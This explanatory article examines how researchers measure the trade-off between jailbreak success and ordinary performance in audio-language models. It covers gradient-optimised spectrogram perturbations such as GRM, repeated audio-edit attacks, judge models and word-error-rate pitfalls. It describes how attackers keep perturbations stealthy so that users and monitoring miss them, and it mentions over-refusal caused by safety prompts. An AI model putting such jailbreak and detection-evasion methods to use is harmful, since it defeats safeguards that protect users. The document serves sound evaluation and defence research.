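# The trade-off between attack strength and task utility in adversarial attacks on multimodal models

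## What is traded against what when a multimodal model is attacked?

A multimodal language model takes in images or sound as well as text, and usually answers in text. Its developers train it to refuse requests that could do harm, such as a request for malware. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. Many jailbreaks rely only on clever wording. Others use adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image or recording that an attacker computes by optimisation to alter what the model does. A person may not notice these changes.

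An attack that stops a voice assistant from refusing harmful requests may have the unintended effect of making it mishear dictation or answer harmless questions badly. Researchers describe this as a trade-off between attack strength and utility, which is how well the model does legitimate work. Attack strength is measured by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a response judged harmful.

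Papers on this trade-off use "utility", or a similar term, for four different quantities, and an attack can ruin one of them without affecting the others. Most of the direct evidence concerns audio-language models, which take sound as well as text, so the easiest way to tell the four apart is to follow a spoken sentence through one of these models.

### From microphone to answer

Suppose somebody asks a voice assistant to write a script that collects users' data and sells it to other companies. The spoken request lasts about four seconds, and the model should refuse it. Later, someone else in the household dictates the message "Tell Anna the dentist moved to Thursday at four," which the model should transcribe.

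The microphone delivers a waveform, a list of numbers that track air pressure. The pipeline described in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) first converts the waveform to 16,000 numbers a second, or 64,000 for the four-second request. It then slides a 25-millisecond window over the waveform in 10-millisecond steps and, at each step, computes the sound's energy in each of 128 frequency ranges. These ranges, called Mel bands, are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. The result is a Mel spectrogram, a grid much like a greyscale picture of the sound, with 128 rows and, for this request, about 400 columns, or some 51,000 values.

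An audio encoder, a neural network often originally built for speech recognition, turns the grid into a much shorter series of vectors. In Qwen2-Audio, a common target in research on audio attacks, each vector covers about 40 milliseconds, according to *Towards Audio Token Compression in Large Audio Language Models* (2025), so the request becomes roughly 100 vectors. It becomes 50 vectors in the two models that *Voxtral* (2025) introduces, and 25 in Qwen3.5-Omni.

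Between the encoder and the language model sits a small connecting part, which Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, call the alignment projector. It brings the sound vectors into the form that the language model uses for text. The language model then receives sound and text as one sequence. Wang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *GRM*, a paper on audio jailbreaks, write this as

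H = [ f_enc(S) ; H_text ]

where S is the spectrogram, f_enc the encoder and H_text the vectors for any written prompt. From H the language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

Refusing and transcribing therefore start from the same vectors. Voxtral, for example, is a single model that replies to spoken questions or, when the input contains a transcription marker, transcribes the speech instead. Its developers split the audio part of its early training evenly between transcribing speech and continuing a spoken passage in text. Anything that disturbs the grid before it reaches the encoder can disrupt either task.

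Some models convert speech into discrete tokens, which are entries from a fixed list, instead of keeping it in continuous form. *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that was first trained on discrete tokens, then switched to continuous features for the later stages because the tokens made fine acoustic detail harder to capture. Luo and colleagues see safety drawbacks in both approaches. Discrete tokens may discard acoustic cues that matter for safety, while continuous features keep those cues but give an attacker more room. Attackers have more room because an optimiser can follow tiny changes in a continuous input, many of which are lost when the input is rounded to a fixed list.

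### Perturbations, budgets and access

The perturbation, δ, is a grid of the same shape as the spectrogram S, and the model receives S + δ in place of S. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to any one value, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. It doesn't limit how many of the 51,000 values change, so two perturbations with the same budget can alter very different amounts of the sound.

To find a useful δ, the attacker usually works with gradients. A gradient shows how much a small increase in each value in the grid would raise or lower the likelihood of the output the attacker wants. Computing it requires access to the inside of the model. Wang and colleagues call this white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's parameters and gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a stricter definition, in which a white-box attacker knows the whole system, including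 the training data. It calls an attacker who has the parameters but not the training data "gray-box". A black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and read outputs. NIST concedes that white-box tests rest on very strong assumptions, but defends them as a way to learn how a system performs against the worst possible adversary. It is plausible that an attacker would have the parameters of a model such as Voxtral, whose weights anyone may download.

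The last distinction in this vocabulary matters most for utility. An input-specific perturbation is one that the attacker computes for a single recording. A universal perturbation is one that the attacker computes once and then adds unchanged to every input. The idea comes from image classification. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single small δ that would change the label k(x) that a classifier gives to most natural images x. Beyond a limit on the size of δ, they required that

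P( k(x + δ) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − η

where 1 − η is the share of images that the perturbation must fool. A fresh image then costs the attacker one addition, where an input-specific attack would need a new round of optimisation. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, carried the idea over to sound, with one barely audible perturbation that makes a speech recogniser mistranscribe arbitrary speech.

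In both of those papers, a wrong label or a wrong transcript counted as success, so attack strength did not have to be traded against task utility. A jailbreak attacker wants the model to stop refusing but would prefer everything else to stay as it was, so a bad transcript becomes a side effect.

### Four things called utility

Wang and colleagues study an attacker who adds a universal perturbation to every spectrogram that reaches the encoder, so it affects the dictated message to Anna as well as the request for the data-selling script. If the assistant mistakenly writes "Thursday at ten" in the message, somebody misses an appointment and starts to wonder what is wrong with the device. Wang and colleagues call this a behavioural footprint, which users or automated monitoring may notice. The attacker therefore wants high utility, which here means good performance on harmless inputs while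 a universal perturbation is present. Researchers usually measure utility by word error rate for transcripts or by a judge model's grades for answers.

How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can switch the perturbation off. An attacker who can would add it only to their own requests, so it would never affect anyone's dictation. The always-on setting better fits an attacker who has tampered with a system that other people use. That is also a demanding assumption, because a Mel spectrogram exists only inside the software, so the attacker must already have access to it. Wang and colleagues list the lack of real-world physical validation among their limitations. They also infer that the damage would lead to discovery, since their utility measures grade transcripts and answers, not whether anybody notices. The inference is reasonable because an assistant that gets every third word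 wrong would soon be examined.

The problem nearly disappears with an input-specific perturbation, because the attacker computes δ for one recording of one request. Other people's dictation reaches the model as plain S, without δ, and the model, whose parameters are unchanged, transcribes it exactly as well as before. A researcher could add that δ to the dictation and count the errors, but an attacker of this kind never does so. Some of the problem remains because the perturbed recording may stay in the conversation, where it is part of the model's input for any harmless question that follows.

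Either kind of perturbation can also make the model misunderstand the harmful request. Wang and colleagues show a failed attack in which the model did not refuse a perturbed request for data-harvesting code, but responded with advice on screenwriting. They call the underlying problem semantic drift, in which the model's reading of the request moves away from what the request says. Utility in this sense is whether the model still understands the harmful request. The attacker wants this high as well, for a more direct reason than stealth, because a model that has misread the request can give a harmful answer to it only by accident.

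When a perturbation reduces the model's comprehension of a request, attack success falls too, so attack strength and task utility do not simply trade off. A perturbation that prevents every refusal by making the request unintelligible is a weak jailbreak, even though counting only non-refusals would rate it as perfect.

Now suppose the model has understood the request and complied. It writes the program. Does the program work? Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, separate these questions for text models. Their success rate is the probability that a jailbreak obtains any answer other than a refusal. Their utility is

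P( answer is correct | answer is not a refusal )

and the condition after the bar is there for a reason. Without it, a feeble attack that mostly meets refusals would look like one that makes the model stupid. They then compare this figure with the accuracy of the same model before anyone taught it to refuse, and call the proportional loss the jailbreak tax.

An evaluator needs this number to estimate real harm. Counting broken programs as successes makes the estimate too high, while assuming that jailbroken models write broken programs may make it far too low. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether a safety case, the structured argument a developer uses to justify releasing a model, can rely on a jailbroken model being less capable than an untouched one.

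It is hard to measure directly how much a jailbreak degrades a model's harmful answers. Nikolić and colleagues point out that telling a good bomb design from a bad one takes expertise, and that without an unrestricted version of the model for comparison, nobody can separate the damage the jailbreak did from what the model never knew. Accuracy is also only part of harm, and they treat separately the question of whether a correct answer helps a criminal who might have found the same information through a search engine.

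The fourth use of the word needs no attacker at all. A vendor can add a universal perturbation of its own, a protective one, that makes the model refuse harmful requests more often. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, propose such a defence for audio-language models and define utility as "performance on benign inputs". They write it as a constraint on the defender. Among all perturbations within the budget, the defender may consider only those for which

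E[ Err( f(M(x) + δ), f(M(x)) ) ] ≤ τ

where x runs over harmless inputs, M(x) is the spectrogram of x, f is the model, Err measures how far two outputs differ, and τ is the damage that the defender will tolerate. The comparison is with the model's own output on the clean input, not with the truth. If the assistant always writes "Hannah" for "Anna", the defence bears no blame for it.

A vendor defending its model has less freedom than an attacker. An attacker knows which request is harmful and can, in principle, perturb only that one. The vendor does not know in advance which recordings are harmful, so it has to add the protective perturbation to all of them, and almost all are dictation, shopping lists and questions about the weather. Customers who were never a threat can then get garbled transcripts or have harmless requests refused, which is known as over-refusal.

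Researchers can use the same test to measure how an attack or a defence affects a model's performance on harmless inputs. They add a universal perturbation to clean speech, have the model transcribe it, and count the wrong words. A low count means that an attack is stealthier or that a defended product is usable. Nikolić and colleagues rightly treat the performance lost to defences as separate from the jailbreak tax, because the tax concerns answers to requests that the model was supposed to refuse.

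The two spoken sentences show that one of these quantities can be a poor guide to another. A universal perturbation might leave the message to Anna intact but produce a screenplay instead of the data-selling script. Another might produce a working program but garble all dictation, which would suit an attacker who needs only one answer and doesn't mind being detected later. An input-specific perturbation might leave dictation unaffected but produce a program full of bugs. A vendor's protective perturbation might block the request as intended but also make the message give Anna the wrong day for the dentist.

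## How are attack success, transcription accuracy and answer quality measured?

To find out whether a perturbation has spoiled the message to Anna, a researcher can compare the model's transcript with the words the speaker said. The usual measure is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the model replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Scoring software aligns the model's transcript with the correct one so that S + D + I is as small as possible.

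Word error rate (WER) gives every word the same weight, however much the meaning depends on it. For example, "Tell Anna the dentist moved to Thursday at four" has nine words. If a model transcribes it as "Tell Hannah the dentist moved Thursday at about four", it has replaced one word, dropped one and added one, so the WER is 3/9, or 33%. Anna would probably still arrive on time. If the model's only mistake is to write "Tuesday" for "Thursday", the WER is 11%, but she misses the appointment.

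Added words increase the numerator but not N, so WER has no upper limit. Suppose somebody dictates "Please water the plants" and the model replies "I am sorry but I cannot help you with that request today." None of the reply's twelve words matches any of the four in the correct transcript, so the software counts four replaced words and eight added ones. The WER is 12/4, or 300%, even though the model may have recognized every word correctly.

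### Mishearing or refusing?

Wang and colleagues measure word error rate (WER) by prompting the target model to transcribe a clip and scoring whatever text it returns. This error rate doesn't distinguish transcription errors from refusals to transcribe.

Jin and colleagues ran into this when they compared ALMGuard with a simpler defence, a safety prompt that reminds the model to behave responsibly. On the same 500 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, adding the safety prompt raised Qwen2-Audio's WER from 6.85% to 33.12%. They suspect that the prompt made the model refuse ordinary requests for transcription. Their other results fit this hypothesis. The same prompt hardly changed the WER of another model, Lyra-Base (9.03% without it, 9.23% with it). On a benchmark of more varied questions, it lowered Qwen2-Audio's average grade only from 6.25 to 5.64 out of 10.

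When a short refusal replaces a longer sentence and no words match, the clip has a word error rate of 100%. If every refusal scored 100% and all clips were equally long, refusals on about 28% of the clips would explain the whole rise. If every refusal scored 300%, 9% of the clips would be enough. So the model may have transcribed between 72% and 91% of the clips as well as before. Reading the 33% error rate as every third word misheard would wrongly blame the audio for a fault in the prompt.

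Jin and colleagues optimise their protective perturbation to make the model refuse, and Wang and colleagues optimise theirs to make it begin a compliant answer. If either effect carries over to a transcription task, any extra words in the output count as errors, even when the model has recognised all the speech correctly.

Researchers could largely resolve this by sorting the outputs into transcripts and other replies before scoring, then reporting the WER of the transcripts and the share of other replies. They could also give the perturbed spectrogram to Whisper, the speech recogniser whose encoder all four of Wang and colleagues' target models use. Whisper transcribes speech rather than replying to it, so if its transcript is also garbled, the perturbation has probably damaged the speech itself.

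### Choices that change the word error rate

Before scoring, Wang and colleagues put both texts into lower case, remove everything that is not a letter and collapse repeated spaces. This sensibly treats "four." and "four" as the same word, but it also deletes digits. If the model writes "Thursday at 4", the software removes the "4" and records a missing word.

The error rate for a whole test also depends on how the clips are combined. Suppose a test has two clips, and the model transcribes the message to Anna perfectly but refuses the request about the plants. Pooling the words gives 12 errors in 13 words, or 92%. Averaging the two clips' separate rates, 0% and 300%, gives 150%. With the second method, a few refusals on very short clips can dominate the result.

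Wang and colleagues' comparison of their perturbation with attacks that add text to a request has a more serious problem. To test the text attacks, they had a synthetic voice read a LibriSpeech transcript together with the attack's text, and they treated the combined text as the correct transcript. The resulting WER measures how well a model transcribes unusual text in a synthetic voice, not how much the attack would harm the transcription of someone else's speech. It is therefore not comparable with the WER of a perturbation added to real recordings.

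### Grading answers

Most questions can be answered correctly in more than one wording, so word error rate (WER) can't measure answer quality. Both groups use a response quality score instead. The model under test answers 800 questions about audio clips from the AIR-Bench-Chat benchmark, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3, grades the answers from 1 to 10.

In Wang and colleagues' version, DeepSeek-V3 grades two answers using the question and a written description of the audio, without access to the clip itself. Each answer gets a single grade for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and comprehensiveness together. If a clip contains a woman asking about a train and the description leaves out that she sounds upset, the judge has no basis for marking down an answer that calls her cheerful. Because the four criteria share one grade, a long, fluent answer with a mistake might also get the same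 grade as a short correct one.

The average also doesn't show how the damage is spread, which would matter to a product team. Under the safety prompt, Qwen2-Audio's average fell by 0.61 points. That could mean that every answer became slightly worse, or that about 93 of the 800 answers dropped to the lowest grade while the rest stayed the same.

Audio edits can raise WER without lowering the response quality score. Wang and colleagues tested edits from the benchmark Jailbreak-AudioBench, which include changes of pitch and speed. On the model LLaMA-Omni2, these edits raised WER from 11.04% to 30.81%, yet the quality score rose from 5.90 to 6.10. It's unlikely that mishearing more words improved the answers. One reason for the result may be that the quality test left out the emotion and accent edits, which the transcription test included. A model can also answer many questions about a clip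 without catching every word, and a difference of 0.2 may be noise in the grading.

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of audio jailbreaks, measures utility as accuracy on 455 spoken multiple-choice questions. Marking with an answer key requires no judge, and anyone can check the results. However, the test measures only whether the model picks the right option, which it will sometimes do by guessing, and not how well it explains anything.

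### Deciding whether an attack worked

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that early studies counted an attack as successful if the response did not open with a stock refusal. By that test, Wang and colleagues' failed attack, which produced screenwriting advice, would count as a success.

Researchers now mostly use models to judge whether an attack succeeded, but these judges do not all apply the same standard. Wang and colleagues use Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to decide whether a response is harmful. Jin and colleagues use a judge trained for SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of refusals. Peng and colleagues have GPT-4o grade each response from 1 to 5 and count a 4 or 5 as success. They reserve 4 for responses that contain prohibited content but do not directly do what the user asked, so an attack can count as successful without giving the attacker what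 they wanted.

The choice of judge can greatly change the result. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) reports that Llama Guard missed many successful jailbreaks of text models that a SORRY-Bench judge caught. The SORRY-Bench judge also makes mistakes. *MetaBreak* (2025) reports that it was reasonably reliable overall, but that the way a response ends may influence its verdict too much. The judge made no mistakes on one attack, which rarely worked and whose few successes were obvious. This suggests that a judge's error rate depends partly on the attack it is judging.

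Mu tested six automatic evaluators on the same human-labelled responses, using the same judge model for the five that needed one. One of the two datasets contains 330 responses, none of them refusals, and people had labelled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. On this set the JailbreakBench evaluator was right 85.5% of the time, but its precision was only 64.7%, so about a third of the responses it classified as successful jailbreaks were not.

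From these figures one can work out that the evaluator declared about 85 successes, of which 55 were real, and missed 18 others. It would therefore report an attack success rate of 26%, where people found 22%. The two rates are close only because many of the mistakes cancel out. The general relation is

measured rate = r·p + f·(1 − p)

where p is the true success rate, r the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Here r is about 0.75 and f about 0.12. With those values, a completely useless attack would appear to succeed 12% of the time, while a perfect one would appear to succeed only 75% of the time. Strong and weak attacks would look more alike than they are.

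JADES, the best evaluator in Mu's comparison, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the response answers each one. It wrongly counted 3.9% of the failures in this dataset as successes, and 5.8% in the other. Mu notes that the researchers who introduced JADES also created one of the datasets, but JADES came first on both.

Wang and colleagues checked Llama Guard 3's judgments against those of three annotators on 20 Qwen2-Audio responses for each method. The table shows how many each judged successful.

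| Input to the model | Llama Guard 3 | Three annotators | Annotators' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests without an attack | 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| Random combinations of audio edits (BoN) | 10 | 8, 9, 6 | 7.7 |
| Edits from Jailbreak-AudioBench | 6 | 6, 5, 4 | 5.0 |
| Requests divided between speech and text (SSJ) | 18 | 16, 14, 13 | 14.3 |
| Wang and colleagues' perturbation (GRM) | 18 | 18, 17, 17 | 17.3 |

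Llama Guard 3 overcounted successes for every attack, but by different amounts. It counted 18 for both GRM and SSJ, while the annotators' counts for the two differed by three. Wang and colleagues conclude that the judge's bias doesn't fully explain their attack's strength, and the table supports them, since the judge overcounted more for the competing attacks. The check is very small, however, and the annotators' own counts for BoN ranged from 6 to 9 out of 20. The comparison also covers only totals, so two people who each count 17 successes may have picked different ones.

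Automatic judges can also undercount successful attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 responses without seeing the automatic grader's verdicts and found 494 successful attacks, compared with the grader's 402. Most of the sample was made up of responses on which the grader had abstained or its repeated judgments had disagreed, so the shortfall is weak evidence of how the grader performs on ordinary responses.

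The check by Peng and colleagues is more thorough and more reassuring. They had GPT-4o judge 1,080 responses three times, and its verdict changed on only 0.83% of them. They also had people label 180 responses, and the labels differed from GPT-4o's on only three, all of which GPT-4o had wrongly called successful. They report a false positive rate of 1.7%, which is three out of all 180 responses, whereas Mu's rate is calculated only over responses that people consider failures. Since Peng and colleagues set out to sample successes and failures evenly, the equivalent figure would be about 3%. That is still low, but judges' error rates should be compared only after checking how each was calculated.

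*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recommends using a judge with a low false positive rate, even if this lowers the measured success of every attack. This is good advice for testing a claim that an attack is strong, but bad advice for testing a claim that a defence is strong, because each success the judge misses makes the defence look better. The same work found that GPT-4 matched the majority of three experts in 88% of cases, compared with 95% agreement among the experts, so some disagreement will remain whether the judge is strict or lenient.

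### Sound quality for human listeners

Papers on audio attacks often add two more measures, PESQ and STOI. PESQ estimates how good speech would sound to a person, and STOI estimates how much of it a person would understand. Software computes both by comparing the altered recording with the original, without using an audio-language model, so neither measures the kinds of utility that matter for a jailbreak. For example, a perturbation that people can barely hear can still ruin a machine's transcript.

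In Wang and colleagues' results, STOI and WER rank two attacks in opposite order. The edits from Jailbreak-AudioBench got a STOI of 0.221, slightly worse than the 0.270 for BoN, but Qwen2-Audio transcribed them with a WER of 11.48%, compared with 48.20% for BoN. This is probably because STOI compares the edited recording with the original moment by moment, so speeding up a recording makes the two mismatch even though a person could easily follow the faster version.

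GRM scored much better than both, with a PESQ of 3.126 and a STOI of 0.978. But its perturbation exists only in the spectrogram, so Wang and colleagues had to reconstruct a recording to compare, which meant estimating information the spectrogram does not contain. The scores support the claim that the perturbation is small, but they describe a reconstruction that the model never received and that no listener would hear in the attack they study.

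### The same model with two different baselines

Wang et al. and Jin et al. both test Qwen2-Audio on 500 LibriSpeech clips and 800 AIR-Bench-Chat items, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Their results for the model without any attack or defense should be about the same, but they aren't.

| Model without attack or defence | Wang and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, WER | 3.03% | 6.85% |
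| Qwen2-Audio, response quality score | 6.99 | 6.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, response quality score | 7.21 | 7.26 |

The two groups probably ran Qwen2-Audio differently, for example with different model versions or prompts. If one group's judge were simply harsher, it should have given Qwen2.5-Omni lower scores as well, and the last row shows that it didn't. The WER could also differ because of the clean-up before scoring or the choice of clips, since Wang and colleagues took the first 500 in the test set and Jin and colleagues drew a sample. If the model failed to transcribe about 20 of the 500 clips and each failure scored 100%, that alone would account for the gap.

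The clean WERs in the two papers differ by 3.82 percentage points, which is more than the effect measured in either paper. Wang and colleagues' attack raises WER from 3.03% to 3.59%, and Jin and colleagues' defence raises it from 6.85% to 8.70%. Comparing the attacked model's 3.59% with the other paper's clean 6.85% would wrongly suggest that the attack improves transcription. The only safe comparison is with the clean baseline in the same paper, and even the size of the increase may not carry over to a set-up with a different baseline.

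Attack success rates have the same problem. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid estimate of its quantity. They liken the usual practice to comparing the share of patients alive after three years on one treatment with the share alive after two years on another.

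BoN provides an example. Peng and colleagues report that it succeeds against Qwen2-Audio 85.4% of the time, and Wang and colleagues report 48.08%. Peng and colleagues made 600 edited versions of each request and counted a success if any of them worked. Wang and colleagues tried one version, chosen at random, because their own attack gets only one attempt. If each attempt had an independent chance p of working, k attempts would succeed with probability

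1 − (1 − p)^k

and with 600 attempts even a 1% chance becomes a near certainty. Real attempts on the same request are not independent, and the two groups also used different requests and judges. Still, neither figure is wrong. One estimates the risk from a persistent attacker and the other the risk from a single try.

### What 104 requests can show

Wang and colleagues test their attack on 104 spoken requests and run the model once on each. On Qwen2-Audio, 96 of the responses count as successful, which is the 92.31% they report. The two decimal places are misleading, because a single request changes the success rate by almost a full percentage point.

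The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.923 and n = 104, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points. Doubling it gives a rough margin of 5 points on either side. The uncertainty is lopsided this close to 100%, since the true rate has more room to be lower than higher. The Wilson interval, a standard correction for this, runs from roughly 85 to 96%. For the human check, where the judge counted 18 successes out of 20, the same method gives 70 to 97%.

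Small differences between variants are therefore weak evidence that one works better than another. When Wang and colleagues remove the part of their method that limits semantic drift, the success rate rises from 92.31% to 94.23%, which is two more successes out of 104 requests. The effect may be real, but 104 requests are too few to rule out chance. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many.

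The interval is also too narrow, because the formula assumes that the requests are independent. They come from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful prompts with many near-duplicates. For example, two of the requests that Wang and colleagues discuss ask for software that takes people's data and passes it to third parties. A model that complies with one is likely to comply with the other, so 104 requests that include such pairs provide less information than 104 unrelated ones. Near-duplicates can also appear in both the training and test data, which makes it easier for a universal perturbation to succeed on requests that are supposed to be new. Peng and colleagues used only 50 AdvBench prompts, a subset from which earlier researchers had removed the duplicates.

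These calculations don't account for the judge's mistakes. Testing more requests would narrow the interval around the judge's verdict even if the judge were consistently wrong.

A sound report would first give results for the clean model, run on the same clips with the same prompts and scoring as the attacked or defended one. It would report refusals and other non-transcripts separately from the word error rate, and give the spread of quality grades as well as their average. For attack success, it would state how many attempts were allowed per request, and near-duplicate requests would be removed before the rest are split into training and test sets. People who don't know the judge's verdicts should label a sample of responses from every attack. About 140 per attack would be enough to estimate a 10% disagreement rate to within 5 percentage points. Since each method faces the same requests,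 the report should also compare methods request by request, which reveals small differences better than comparing their overall success rates. The responses should be shared where it is safe, at least with other researchers, so that someone with a better judge can rescore them.

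## How much ordinary performance does a stronger audio attack cost?

A stronger audio attack can do less damage to ordinary performance than a weaker one. Wang and colleagues jailbroke Qwen2-Audio on 92% of harmful requests with a perturbation that raised the model's word error rate by about half a percentage point. Another of their perturbations succeeded 77% of the time and made the model get a quarter of all words wrong.

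The GRM study provides the most direct evidence on this question. GRM confines a universal perturbation to part of the sound spectrum and penalises changes in the encoder's output. For each of four models, the researchers computed a perturbation from 416 spoken AdvBench requests and tested it on the other 104. To measure utility, they added the same perturbation to the 500 LibriSpeech clips and 800 audio questions.

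### More coverage, more errors

The most informative results come from tests on Qwen2-Audio in which Wang and colleagues removed or changed one part of the attack at a time. In the table, 48 bands make up three eighths of the spectrum.

| Perturbation | Successes out of 104 | Attack success rate | WER | Response quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 19.23% | 3.03% | 6.99 |
| Unoptimised noise | 22 | 21.15% | 3.29% | 6.62 |
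| Full spectrum, no penalty | 80 | 76.92% | 25.46% | 5.48 |
| Full spectrum, with penalty | 82 | 78.85% | 13.72% | 5.58 |
| 48 random bands | 86 | 82.69% | 4.12% | 6.54 |
| 48 chosen bands, no penalty | 98 | 94.23% | 3.98% | 6.59 |
| 48 chosen bands, with penalty (GRM) | 96 | 92.31% | 3.59% | 6.66 |

Qwen2-Audio gets about one word in 33 wrong without an attack and one in 28 wrong with GRM, a difference few people would notice. With the full-spectrum perturbation, it gets one in four wrong, or about two words in the nine-word message to Anna.

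Of the five optimised perturbations, the one that damages utility most is the least successful. If attackers had to give up utility to gain success, it should be the most successful. Wang and colleagues also varied how much of the spectrum the perturbation covered, testing six levels from an eighth to all of it. As coverage grew, the success rate rose and then fell, while WER kept climbing.

Some of these differences are more reliable than others. GRM succeeded on 14 more requests than the full-spectrum version with the same penalty, a gap that would occur by chance only about once in 200 comparisons. The 48 random bands beat that full-spectrum version by only four requests, too few to mean much. GRM's lead of ten over the random bands is statistically borderline, and a different random set might have done better or worse. The table gives one result per row and doesn't show how much results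 vary across repeated training runs.

Full coverage doesn't make an attack inherently weaker. A full-spectrum optimiser can leave 80 of the 128 bands alone, so it could have found GRM's perturbation. It either failed to find anything as good, or found a perturbation that worked better on the 416 training requests than on new ones. A better search might close the gap in attack success.

The noise row is a useful control because it shows that sound at this level does not jailbreak the model unless it is optimised. The quality scores are less helpful. Noise lowered the score by 0.37 and GRM lowered it by 0.33, so on this measure the successful jailbreak did no more harm than the noise. However, the noise may have been quieter on average than GRM's perturbation, even within the same budget.

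The table doesn't include unoptimised noise across the full spectrum, so we can't tell how much of the 25% comes from disturbing more of the sound and how much from optimising for a jailbreak. Some of those errors may be replies that the model gave instead of a transcript. The next section discusses the causes.

### The penalty is a real but small exchange

The effect of the drift penalty is more like a conventional trade-off. On the chosen bands, adding it reduced the attacker's successes by two out of 104 and lowered WER from 3.98% to 3.59%.

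That improvement is small when counted in words. LibriSpeech's clean test set has 2,620 clips and 5.4 hours of speech, according to *FT-Boosted SV* (2025). If Wang and colleagues used that set, as the low error rates suggest, their 500 clips last about an hour and contain roughly 10,000 words, so the penalty prevented about 39 word errors.

A difference of two requests could easily be chance, but the other three models showed the same pattern. With the penalty, the attack had six fewer successes on Qwen2.5-Omni, two fewer on MERaLiON and one fewer on LLaMA-Omni2, while WER fell on all three by between 0.36 and 1.53 percentage points. Over the four models, the attacker lost 11 successes out of 416. Every model received the same requests, so the four results are not independent, but the most natural reading is that the penalty causes a small, real drop in attack success.

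On the full spectrum, the penalty nearly halved Qwen2-Audio's WER, and the attack succeeded on two more requests. An attacker who starts with a crude perturbation can apparently reduce the damage to ordinary performance without weakening the attack. Further reductions seem to weaken it only when little damage is left.

### The model that needed full coverage

Averaged across models, GRM has an attack success rate of 88.46% and raises the word error rate (WER) from 6.33% without an attack to 10.45%. The results differ greatly between models.

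| Model | Attack success rate, without and with GRM | WER, without and with GRM | Quality score, without and with GRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 19.23% → 92.31% | 3.03% → 3.59% | 6.99 → 6.66 |
| MERaLiON | 6.73% → 92.31% | 4.93% → 6.71% | 6.66 → 6.62 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 25.96% → 81.73% | 11.04% → 15.51% | 5.90 → 5.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 19.23% → 87.50% | 6.32% → 16.00% | 7.21 → 6.21 |

LLaMA-Omni2 and MERaLiON responded to coverage much as Qwen2-Audio did, but Qwen2.5-Omni did not. Even when Wang and colleagues perturbed three quarters of its spectrum, the attack succeeded on only 27 of the 104 requests, seven more than without an attack. When they perturbed all of it, the attack succeeded on 91. WER rose to two and a half times its clean value, and the quality score fell by a full point, the largest drop GRM caused on any model.

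On this model, the attacker had to give up utility to gain more successes. The result also raises doubts about the method, because adding the last quarter of the spectrum, the bands GRM had ranked as least worth perturbing, brought 64 more successes.

Wang and colleagues explain this by calling Qwen2.5-Omni a stronger and more defensive target, but their figures don't fit that explanation well. Without an attack, Qwen2.5-Omni gave harmful responses exactly as often as Qwen2-Audio. Four of the five rival attacks they tested worked better on Qwen2.5-Omni, including random audio edits from Jailbreak-AudioBench, which succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 49% on Qwen2-Audio. Qwen2.5-Omni seems to resist narrow perturbations in particular, and nobody has shown why.

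With the number of bands held constant, the choice of bands made a large difference to the attack's success rate and almost none to word error rate (WER). Wang and colleagues tested this by choosing the bands with a slightly different version of the speech recogniser Whisper. On LLaMA-Omni2, success fell from 82% to 55%, while WER went from 15.51% to 15.69%. On MERaLiON, success fell from 92% to 78%, and WER went from 6.71% to 6.94%. The weaker attacks therefore harmed transcription about as much as the stronger ones.

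The second experiment tested perturbations on models other than the one they were computed for. The success rate usually fell, and WER often rose. The perturbation for Qwen2.5-Omni transferred best, succeeding on LLaMA-Omni2 71% of the time, but it raised that model's WER to 42.96%, compared with 15.51% for a perturbation computed for LLaMA-Omni2 itself. Part of the extra damage probably comes from the Qwen2.5-Omni perturbation's full coverage. GRM does little harm to ordinary performance on Qwen2-Audio when the attacker has that model's own parameters, but an attacker working from a substitute model should expect a worse trade-off.

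### An uneven comparison with other attacks

Wang and colleagues also claim that GRM preserves utility better than existing attacks. Averaged over the four models, their results for the audio attacks are:

| Attack | Attack success rate | WER | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations of audio edits (BoN) | 56.97% | 68.80% | 4.09 |
| Edits from Jailbreak-AudioBench | 54.09% | 16.77% | 6.30 |
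| Requests divided between speech and text (SSJ) | 90.39% | not measured | not measured |
| GRM | 88.46% | 10.45% | 6.33 |

Wang and colleagues tested two of these rivals with only one random version of each request, which removed the attacks' main strength, repetition. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, allowed up to 7,200 edited versions of each request and reached success rates of 59% to 87% on four audio models. They describe such models as "generally robust to individual augmentations", so they did not expect a single edit to be a strong attack.

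In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) made 32 versions of each of 262 requests, using different combinations of audio edits, and counted a success if any version worked. This raised the attack success rate on Qwen2-Audio from 13.3% to 48.8%. When they tested 20 edits one at a time, only one raised the rate, by 1.1 points.

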